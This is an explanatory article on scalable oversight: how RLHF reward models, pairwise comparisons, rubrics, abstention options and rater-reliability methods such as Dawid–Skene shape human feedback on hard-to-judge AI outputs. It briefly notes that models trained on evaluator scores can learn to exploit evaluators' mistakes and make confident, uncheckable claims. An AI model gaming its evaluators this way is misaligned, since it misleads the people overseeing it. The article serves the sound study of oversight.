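# Scalable human oversight: getting reliable human feedback on AI outputs that are hard to judge

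## Why human feedback fails on work that people cannot easily judge

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on outputs that the supervisor could not reliably judge unaided. Researchers at Google DeepMind call it amplified oversight. It grew out of a common way of training language models, in which people mark the answers they prefer and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. People asked to judge proofs in a branch of mathematics they don't know will still mark preferences, but those preferences may depend more on a proof's length or confident tone than on its quality.

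### How training on human judgements works

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has three steps. First, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and an evaluator marks which are better. Second, the developer fits another model, the reward model, to these judgements, usually with the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and it is trained to give higher scores to answers that evaluators would prefer. Third, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

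OpenAI built InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, in this way. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), the company first trained GPT-3 on answers that people had written. It then collected comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and trained the language model against it. Evaluators significantly preferred the result to GPT-3.

In symbols, the last step looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

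$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer and $R$ the reward model's score. The second term measures how far the model has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, its state before this step, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. No term measures correctness. $R$ predicts what evaluators would approve of, so if they tend to approve of confident claims they cannot check, the model is rewarded for making them.

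The reward model saves labour, because reinforcement learning needs scores for far more outputs than people could read. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for this approach, lists as the approach's first advantage that the user need not give feedback on every interaction. It also states the assumption behind the approach, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. If so, people can train a model to do things that they could not do themselves, since they only have to recognise good work.

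### Two meanings of "scalable"

Dario Amodei and colleagues posed the problem of scalable oversight in 2016. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) summarises the original definition as the problem of using limited amounts of human oversight effectively in training. For example, the owner of an office-cleaning robot wants an office that would satisfy her after a few hours of close inspection. She can judge whether an office is clean, but she doesn't have time to inspect it that closely for each of thousands of training runs, so the robot learns from a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

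In later definitions, the difficulty lies in the judging itself. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe success as feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. An ordinary evaluator could not meet that standard even with more time, because she could not understand some of the reasons.

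"Scalable" can mean covering very many outputs, or covering outputs beyond the evaluator's ability. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, uses the term for both, and people often switch between the two meanings. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a similar distinction. It classes mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care as tractable, but calls it a fundamental limitation that people can judge hard examples badly even with perfect information and extended time.

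Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, isolate the problem of volume, where an expert can judge each output but not enough of them. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write thousand-word short stories, with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for a human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores improved the stories a great deal, but it took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. At fifteen minutes a story, a human expert would need 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years, to grade that many. They then trained a small grading model to imitate the expert's written assessments, and updated it with new assessments as the story-writing model trained. This recovered around 80% of the improvement with up to twenty times fewer expert judgements. The result is encouraging for work that an expert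 can judge but not in bulk, though it doesn't apply to work that the expert would misjudge.

It is debatable whether the volume of AI output or its difficulty will become a problem for reviewers first. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm reviewers long before the content exceeds what experts can understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of the companies' new code. But for evaluators without expert knowledge, plenty of today's output is already too difficult to judge, even with extra time.

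### What programs and AI raters can take over

Developers can train models on some tasks without human judgement by using a verifiable reward, which is a score from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known final answer. The training objective is the same, except that $R(x,y)$ is now the output of a program, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The verifiable tasks listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) are mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that can be looked up in a database, and games with a winner. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, adds retrieval and grounding (finding a fact, or marking the right region of an image). It advises developers to make a task verifiable whenever they can, but acknowledges that this is mostly hard to do for open-ended helpfulness.

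Verifiable rewards are appealing because they don't need a reward model, whose learned imitation of human preferences can go wrong. But the check can still be faulty. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examined checkers for mathematics, code and structured tool calls, and showed that realistic bugs let whole regions of wrong answers pass, which optimisation can then find. A correct check may also be too narrow. For example, code can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore treats verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, which it considers still necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks.

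Researchers call the remaining work "fuzzy", a word that covers tasks of quite different difficulty. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, contrast crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, with fuzzy ones, where the criteria are hard to state and reasonable experts may differ. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy because nobody can write down the rule, but people do it well. Bowkis and colleagues put ordinary writing in the same group. Ye and Benton chose short stories because they are hard to verify, in the sense that no program can grade a story even though a reader can. The troublesome tasks are those where human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding what an experiment implies about a model's safety, and Ye and Benton name alignment research, diplomacy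 and moral philosophy among the fields that are difficult to supervise.

A developer can also use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which is RLHF with an AI rater's judgements in place of people's. The name comes from Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that Shah and colleagues describe. People write a set of rules, a model uses them to criticise and revise answers, and the results are used for further training. A more recent variant gives the AI rater a checklist. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), each prompt comes with criteria $c_j$ and weights $w_j$, which are positive for features that a good answer should have and negative for faults. The AI rater marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and a formula combines the marks into one reward. The paper calls such rewards "semi-verifiable".

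AI raters are cheap and fast enough to handle the volume of work, but hard outputs remain a problem because someone still has to establish that the AI rater is right. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* compares its training rater with a more trusted one and cautions that agreement between the two does not establish that either is correct. Frontier training still uses preference data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could cover judgements by both people and AI raters.

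### When checking is easier than producing

Everything so far assumes that a person can recognise good work she could not have done herself. Shah and colleagues compare this to the distinction in the theory of computation between problems a computer can solve quickly (P) and problems whose solutions it can check quickly (NP). Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, though filling it in may take an hour. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives mathematical proofs and protein folding as cases where people can safely use AI without understanding how it reached the answer, because the answer is much easier to check than to find.

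*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* concedes an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes. If the question is whether a bridge design is safe and the model answers only "yes", the evaluator has nothing to inspect and must work out the answer herself. The paper proposes requiring an explanation as well, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This remedy depends on that being true of the task at hand, since a fluent explanation of a wrong answer helps the evaluator only if she can find the error in it.

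Checking work can stop being easier than producing it for several reasons, which call for different remedies. One reason is that people lack the expertise. The agenda's example is x86 machine code, which most people cannot read. Another is that they lack the time. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. An expert lawyer could judge any clause, but verifying a whole contract would take her so long that labelling even one would be prohibitively expensive. If something pointed her to the few lines that might be flawed, she could quickly decide whether they were.

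The problem is harder to fix when the evidence is hidden from the evaluator. She sees an answer and perhaps some stated reasons, but the facts that would expose an error are in a source she cannot open or inside the model. Shah and colleagues raise the possibility that some of a model's judgements have no short justification because they rest on statistical patterns across a large body of data. Asking the model to explain such a judgement may not help the evaluator much.

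People also cannot easily judge work whose consequences appear late. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives the example of thalidomide, which chemists synthesised before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. No inspection at the time could have replaced years of observation. Bowkis and colleagues think the danger of finding errors late sets AI safety research apart from most science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics could tolerate that delay, but a mistaken finding that a powerful AI system is safe may lead a developer to deploy it before anyone discovers the error. This argument rests on history and the structure of the task, with no measured error rate behind it, but it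 explains why waiting for the outcome is a poor way to check some judgements.

### A literature review with fifty claims

Suppose a model has written a literature review containing 50 factual claims, each with a citation, and the evaluator has one hour and no training in the field. This is an ordinary case, since *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes checking the facts in AI outputs as a problem that is already challenging for people.

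If she spreads the hour evenly, each claim gets 72 seconds, which is enough to see that the cited paper exists and perhaps to read its abstract. If she spends ten minutes on a claim and looks at the evidence, she gets through six. Say that five of the 50 claims are false and she picks her six at random. The probability that she picks none of the false ones is

$$\binom{45}{6}\Big/\binom{50}{6}\approx 0.51$$

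so about half the time she finds nothing wrong. With a single false claim the figure is 44/50, or 0.88. Both numbers assume that she recognises a false claim whenever she checks one, which is generous to somebody who may not know that a term has a special meaning in the field, or that the journal behind a paywall later retracted the paper.

A program could confirm for the evaluator that each cited paper exists and that a quoted number appears in it, but it could not decide whether the review is fair. Fifty true claims can add up to a misleading review if the model left out the one large study that contradicts them, and the evaluator could check every sentence without noticing the omission. People might discover the error only when an experiment based on the review fails.

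To get a usable judgement from this evaluator, the developer first has to choose what to ask her: which of two reviews is better, how good one review is on a scale, or whether a particular claim is right. She and her colleagues will make mistakes, and the developer needs to know whether these are random slips, errors they all share, or real disagreement about what a good review is. A model trained to score well may also learn to exploit the mistakes. The developer can choose among several kinds of AI help. AI raters can judge some of the claims for her, a model can write a critique that points her to likely flaws, the developer can split the review into parts she can check, or two models can debate, arguing for opposing verdicts while she decides between them. Any of these procedures can produce confident wrong verdicts, so before relying on one the developer has to test it on material where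 somebody already knows the right answer.

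## Choosing between comparisons, ratings and correctness checks

In RLHF, developers usually ask evaluators which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

### Why comparison became the standard question

In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one on its own. An evaluator who can't decide whether a literature review deserves six or seven out of ten may have no trouble choosing the better of two reviews. Evaluators making comparisons also don't need to agree on a scale. A strict evaluator and a generous one might give the same review a five and an eight, but still agree on which of two reviews is better.

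*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an evaluator scores one by one. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to answer each of 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers judged the responses in both ways. The rankings from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order (1 is a perfect match), while rubric scores had a correlation of 0.150. Comparisons also took less than half the time. The advantage was smaller for individual judgements, where comparisons matched the intended order about 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%.

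These lawyers were judging work in their own profession, so the result may not hold for people judging work outside their field, who may rely on length or polish. Yang and colleagues point out that evaluators can agree closely because they are all reacting to the same surface features.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The reward model's scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the chance that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

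$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance. Turning the formula round gives the gap that corresponds to any preference rate $p$:

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 73% of evaluators prefer A to B, A's score is about 1 point higher than B's. At 90% the gap is about 2.2 points, and at 99% it is about 4.6. These gaps add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A is about 2 points above C and should beat it 88% of the time. The developer gets this prediction without asking anyone to compare A with C.

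In RLHF, evaluators rarely judge the same pair more than once or twice, so the developer can't measure a preference rate for each pair. Instead, training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\ln P(w\succ l)$ for each winner $w$ and loser $l$. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a gradient of size $1-P(w\succ l)$, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.01 when the gap reaches 4.6. Similar answers end up with similar scores, so the reward model can score answers that nobody has judged.

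### What a comparison leaves out

The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of an improvement from how consistently people choose it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows why this can mislead. Suppose one correction removes an obvious spelling mistake, and another replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. If people prefer the corrected answer 99% of the time in both cases, the model assigns each correction a reward gap of 4.6, and training treats the two as equally valuable.

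The scores also have no zero point. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change its predictions. Evaluators compare answers to the same prompt, so the scores would fit the data equally well if a different constant were added for each prompt. A high score therefore means that evaluators prefer an answer to the others for the same prompt, though all of them may be bad.

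An evaluator who compares two answers has no way to report that both are wrong, which is a serious problem on hard material. If two literature reviews both misstate the main study's result, she still has to choose one, and training then makes reviews like it more likely. Fang and colleagues describe extensions of the comparison model that allow ties. She then doesn't have to choose, but a tie between two excellent reviews looks the same in the data as a tie between two false ones.

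A single score per answer also cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles arise when people judge different pairs by different qualities.

Cycles can also appear when every evaluator is consistent. Suppose one evaluator cares most about accuracy and ranks three reviews A, B, C from best to worst. Another cares most about coverage and ranks them B, C, A, and a third cares most about clarity and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three evaluators then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three reviews the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although one review in each pair is actually preferred 67% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds the same mechanism a plausible explanation for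 cycles in language models' choices.

Researchers have built reward models that can represent cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score, and computes a preference from the two lists together. This method fits the data better, but it doesn't produce a single ranking from best to worst, so the developer still has to decide what the trained model should aim for.

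Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the real preference rates, averaged over the pairs that evaluators compared. More data doesn't remove the remaining error. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fitted the model and 6.6 points when they didn't.

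To make hard material easier to judge, a developer could correct one false claim in a review and ask evaluators to compare the two versions, so that they only have to examine one difference. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits if the preferred and rejected answers come from independent processes. They warn that editing one answer to make the other breaks this condition. The model may still fit such pairs, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

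The choice of pairs matters even when the model fits. If no comparison or chain of comparisons links two groups of answers, the data cannot show which group is better. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them on general-purpose questions. Accuracy was 82.2% after training on comparisons from the same general-purpose dataset and 74.0% after training on a dataset that emphasises safety. The correct answers for the test came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with people.

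### Asking how much better an answer is

Comparisons are ordinal feedback, meaning they show which answer is better but not by how much. Cardinal feedback also records the size of the difference. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm can always find the developer's preferred model from ordinal feedback alone.

Their proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose the first model gives better medical advice and the second spells better. A hospital and a proofreading service agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they produce identical comparison data. But the hospital wants the first model and the proofreading service wants the second. An algorithm that uses only the comparisons must choose the same model for both, so one of them gets the wrong model, no matter how many more comparisons of the same kind they collect.

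Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five evaluators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. On a money scale, five units are worth five times as much as one, which is not true of points on an ordinary rating scale. The evaluators reported that the extra question added roughly 6–10% to the time for each pair.

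The researchers then compared two versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. One version used only the direction of each preference, and the other used the stated payments. They ran three experiments:

- **Choosing between two models.** The models differed on only three prompts, so evaluators could say which they preferred overall. The version with payments favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, against 83.29% for ordinary DPO.
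- **Training on simulated preferences.** An existing reward model stood in for the evaluators. Training on the size of each preference produced a 50% higher average reward, but these labels had none of the noise in human answers.
- **Training on the human payments.** Both versions favoured the preferred answer about equally often on new pairs (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers weighted the pairs by stated payment, the version with payments led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on pairs that differed only in style.

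The first experiment is the most direct evidence because it checks the result against what people wanted from a whole model. The third shows the expected trade-off, with modest gains on important differences and losses on stylistic ones.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) infers the relative strength of preferences from data that developers may already have. It ranks comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to score the two responses further apart when the preference is stronger. On a dataset with four judgements per pair, using agreement between evaluators to indicate strength raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Using evaluators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response times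 did not help.

Agreement doesn't solve the problem of the spelling fix, though, because everybody would agree on that correction too. Agreement shows how certain people are that one answer is better, while the payments are meant to measure how much the difference matters.

### How binary answers can give a better ranking

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that discarding the strength of each preference can make a ranking more accurate. They consider a simple counting method that adds up all the answers and ranks the item with the higher total first.

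Their model gives each answer a number $k$, positive for a preference for A and negative for B, with larger numbers for stronger preferences. If $\gamma$ is the true gap between the items, the probability of each answer is

$$P(Y=k)\propto \exp\big(\phi(\operatorname{sign}(k)\,\gamma)+\psi(k)\big)$$

The function $\phi$ makes the better item more likely to win, while $\psi$ sets how often people give strong or weak answers. Only $\phi$ depends on the true gap between the items, so once an evaluator has chosen a side, the strength of her answer tells us nothing more about the gap, and adding up strengths only adds noise.

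Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer A to B, and everyone is equally likely to call their preference slight (1 point) or strong (3 points), whichever side they choose. With 100 evaluators, a normal approximation gives a 2% chance that counting votes picks B, and a 3.5% chance that adding up points does. If instead everyone who prefers A does so strongly and everyone who prefers B does so slightly, the sum of points would almost never be wrong, so it would be well worth asking evaluators how strong their preferences are.

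The result therefore depends on whether stated strength reflects a real difference. It also applies to the counting method with enough comparisons. A method that fitted the model properly would give no weight to uninformative strengths. Xu and colleagues tested their claim on film ratings and found that votes predicted the direction of unseen preferences better than sums of rating differences. That test favours votes, because the majority's direction is the best guess at the direction of another person's preference.

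The two papers also address different problems. Xu and colleagues want to put items in the right order, while Whitfill and Slocum want to know how much quality to give up on one prompt for an improvement on another. Even a perfect ranking for each prompt wouldn't be enough to decide that. A developer can reasonably record both the direction and the strength of each preference, since she can't recover the strengths later if she never asked for them. She can then check whether other evaluators judging the same pairs agree more often with the strong preferences than with the weak ones.

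### Ratings, rubrics and verdicts

If the evaluator with one hour and a 50-claim literature review has to compare it with another review of the same length, she must read 100 claims at 36 seconds each. Her choice will probably reflect overall impressions, and it won't record which claims were false. Even experts find such comparisons difficult. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing long research reports agreed on 71.4% of pairs.

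An evaluator giving a numerical rating reads one review instead of the two needed for a comparison, so she has twice as long for each claim. She can also give two bad reviews two out of ten each, which a comparison doesn't allow. But she has to decide what a seven means, and her standard may drift during the day or differ from her colleagues'. The developer can adjust for an evaluator who always marks low, but the adjustment may also erase a real difference in quality if she received worse reviews.

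Written guidelines make a rating scale clearer, but a rater comparing two answers can already measure one against the other. *MENLO* (2025) tested AI raters on how natural text sounded in 47 languages and found that detailed guidelines improved comparisons by only about 1%, less than they improved individual ratings.

A rubric breaks the rating into separate questions. For the literature review, these might be whether it includes the largest studies, reports contrary evidence and draws conclusions that follow from its sources. This leaves a record of why the review got its score, and the developer can reuse the criteria with other evaluators or an AI rater. But an expert has to write the criteria, and scoring each one takes time. Yang and colleagues describe two common errors. An evaluator's general impression can influence her marks on every criterion, and a rubric can omit qualities that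 its author didn't anticipate.

A bad rubric can mislead an evaluator who would otherwise do well. In *RubricBench* (2026), people chose the better of two answers 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by a model, where random guessing would give 50%. One of the model's rubrics ranked following the user's literal instructions above safety, so an answer that broke the safety policy was accepted. Having a model write the rubric saves experts time, but an expert still needs to check it.

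The evaluator could instead mark individual claims as correct or incorrect, though she has time to check only six closely. Her verdicts mean the same thing across prompts, and the developer can compare them with gold labels (judgements trusted as correct). But her verdicts don't distinguish a small slip from a dangerous error, or show what the review left out.

Evaluators also need a rule for answers that are partly right. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to judge short medical answers written by AI models. The physicians were told to count incomplete or vague answers as incorrect, and they could see a reference answer. Even so, their average agreement was only 0.612 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

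A form that offers only "correct" and "incorrect" also forces the evaluator to guess about claims she can't check. If 45 of the 50 claims are true, she can mark every claim correct and be right 90% of the time, but her false positive rate, the share of false claims she marks correct, would be 100%.

### Adding a "cannot assess" option

The physicians in the study by Philipp and colleagues could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and they did so more often on questions they found difficult. Specialists need this option too. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, labelled some examples "unfamiliar". They also said they could not guarantee that revised answers contained no new errors.

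Seven of the nine AI raters that Philipp and colleagues tested abstained in at most 0.51% of cases, and two of the strongest gave a definite verdict on every answer. A developer who replaces physicians with these raters would lose most of the information about which answers are hard to judge.

Abstentions are useful only if the developer acts on them. Suppose evaluators mark 30 of the 50 claims correct and 5 incorrect, and cannot assess the other 15. If the developer leaves out those 15, 86% of the claims appear to be true. Even if every verdict is right, the real figure could be from 60% to 90%, and the unassessed claims are likely to be the hardest ones. The developer could send them to an expert, which costs more but limits the expert's work to the claims that the evaluators could not assess.

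The option to abstain can also become an easy way to avoid work. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions on which language models chose "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models answered about 66% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They would still have been wrong a third of the time, so abstaining may have been sensible where errors are serious. People who are paid per item might also overuse the option. The developer can guard against this by asking them to give a best guess with each abstention and to say whether they lacked expertise, access to the source, or time.

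## Telling random error, shared error and real disagreement apart

Suppose three evaluators check the same claim in a literature review, and two accept it while one rejects it. The dissenter may have misread the claim, she may be the only one who knows the field, or she may have interpreted "supported by the evidence" more strictly than the others did. A developer sees the same two-to-one vote in each case, but should go with the majority in the first, trust the dissenter in the second, and reword the instruction in the third.

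### Agreement and accuracy

Developers measure an evaluator's false positive rate and her accuracy, which is the share of her verdicts that match the gold labels. But gold labels can be wrong. If one in ten is wrong, an evaluator who never makes a mistake will score 90% on accuracy. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested people and AI models only on datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate.

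Without gold labels, developers often measure how far evaluators agree with each other. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same verdict. It can be high by chance. If two evaluators each accept 90% of claims at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each evaluator accepted claims at her usual rate but chose which ones at random. For the two random evaluators, both numbers are 0.82, so kappa is 0.

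Kappa doesn't correct for mistakes that evaluators share. Suppose two people with no training in a field check 100 claims, and both tend to accept whatever sounds plausible:

| | Both accept | Only A accepts | Only B accepts | Both reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 38 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 60 |
| False claims | 22 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 40 |
| All claims | 60 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 90 claims. Each accepts 65, so $p_e=0.65^2+0.35^2=0.545$ and kappa is 0.78, which looks like strong agreement. But each judges only 55 claims correctly and accepts 25 of the 40 false ones, a false positive rate of 62.5%. Someone who accepted every claim without reading it would have judged 60 correctly.

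### What majority voting can correct

When several evaluators judge the same item, the developer can take the most common verdict. This works well against random slips, because other evaluators are unlikely to make the same slip on the same item. If five evaluators are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}0.75^k\,0.25^{5-k}\approx 0.90$$

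In practice the gain can be much smaller. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, which had 5.5 ratings per item on average, majority voting raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%. The study counted ties as "Inaccurate", which may have lowered the second figure slightly. The larger problem is that the formula assumes every item is equally difficult and evaluators err independently.

Unequal difficulty alone can remove the whole gain from majority voting. If evaluators are always right on half the items and can only guess on the other half, each is right 75% of the time. A majority of five is also right 75% of the time, because a majority of guesses is no more accurate than a single guess.

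On items where most evaluators make the same mistake, a majority vote is less accurate than a single evaluator. Suppose evaluators are right 87.5% of the time on four-fifths of the items, but only 25% of the time on the rest, where a plausible falsehood misleads most of them. Their average accuracy is again 75%. A majority of five gets 98% of the ordinary items right but only 10% of the misleading ones, or 81% overall. These numbers are invented, and other combinations would fit, but they come close to what Jain and colleagues found. With a thousand evaluators the figure would be 80%, because the majority would be right on every ordinary item and wrong on every misleading one.

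People and AI models also make some of the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, but only 36.7% of the time on questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. Errors by people and a model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for errors by Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A second AI rater may therefore repeat more of the first one's mistakes than a group of people would.

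### Estimating reliability without gold labels

A majority vote counts everyone equally, though some evaluators are better than others. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each evaluator's reliability from the verdicts alone. They wanted to establish the facts about patients from records that didn't always agree. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the method a workhorse of crowdsourced labelling.

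The method gives each evaluator a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each verdict for each true answer. If evaluators can only accept or reject claims, two numbers are enough: how often she accepts true claims and how often she accepts false ones. Nobody knows which claims are true, so the method works towards an answer in rounds:

1. It takes the majority verdict on each claim as a provisional answer.
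2. It compares each evaluator's verdicts with the provisional answers to estimate her two rates. It also estimates what share of all claims are true.
3. It uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is true.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

The calculation in step 3 is

$$P(T=t\mid y_1,\dots,y_M)\;\propto\;\pi_t\prod_{j=1}^{M}C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

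where $\pi_t$ is the share of claims whose true answer is $t$, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}$ is the probability that evaluator $j$ gives the verdict $y_j$ when the true answer is $t$.

Suppose half of all claims are true. Evaluator A accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, while B and C each accept 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. On one claim, B and C accept and A rejects. The weight for "true" is $0.5\times0.1\times0.6\times0.6=0.018$, and the weight for "false" is $0.5\times0.9\times0.4\times0.4=0.072$. The claim is therefore false with probability 0.8, although the majority accepted it. In the next round, it counts as 0.8 of a false claim and 0.2 of a true one.

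The method needs many verdicts from each evaluator because it has to estimate two numbers per person when there are two possible verdicts, and 20 on a five-point scale. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full version often overfits small datasets, treating chance patterns as real.

It also assumes that an evaluator is equally likely to err on every claim with the same true answer. GLAD, a later model described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), accounts for how easy each claim is. The probability of a right answer is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$, where $\alpha$ is the evaluator's ability and $\beta$ is the claim's easiness. When $\beta$ is near zero, even a capable evaluator can only guess. But according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix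 Factorization* (2021), it is unclear whether the verdicts contain enough information to determine all the parameters in such models.

The worst failure occurs when most evaluators share an error. Suppose four laypeople and one expert judge 100 claims, of which 60 are true, 20 are obviously false and 20 are false in a way that only the expert notices. Each layperson accepts the same 80 claims, and the expert accepts only the 60 true ones. The method starts from the majority verdict, so it treats all 80 claims as true. It then estimates that the laypeople make no errors and that the expert rejects a quarter of true claims, and further rounds don't change these estimates. The expert is actually always right, and the laypeople accept half of the false claims.

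The method goes wrong because it assumes that evaluators err independently, so it counts one misconception shared by four people as four separate pieces of evidence. The verdicts alone cannot show whether the majority is usually right. The model would fit them equally well if every true claim were false, every false claim were true, and the evaluators' rates changed to match. Starting from the majority vote simply assumes that the majority is usually right. The developer can test that assumption by getting gold labels for some of the 20 claims on which the expert disagreed with all the other evaluators.

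Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the Dawid–Skene method to comparisons of AI answers. An evaluator can prefer either answer or call a tie, and her reliability score is the average of her chances of being right in these three cases. Huang and colleagues then discard the pairs that the method considers ties. In training, they give the remaining pairs more weight when reliable evaluators agree:

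$$\text{weight}=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(1-H)+1\big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the votes, which is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split. With equally reliable evaluators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a three-to-two vote gets 0.51, so contested pairs still have considerable influence.

On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, the method classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% for ordinary voting. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI rater compares answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, was 46.6%, against 43.7% with ordinary labels. Using the weights without the reliability estimates gave 42.5%, so the gain depended on the estimates. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse on the same test with the new method (77.1%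 against 78.2%). Because the test measures an AI rater's preferences, even the improvements don't establish that the method inferred the right labels.

The study also shows that developers need to record who made each judgement and collect enough judgements from each evaluator. Some evaluators got reliability scores below 0.4 mainly because they had labelled very few pairs. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, didn't identify evaluators, so Huang and colleagues used each judgement's position in the list as a stand-in for a person.

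### Estimates of error in public preference data

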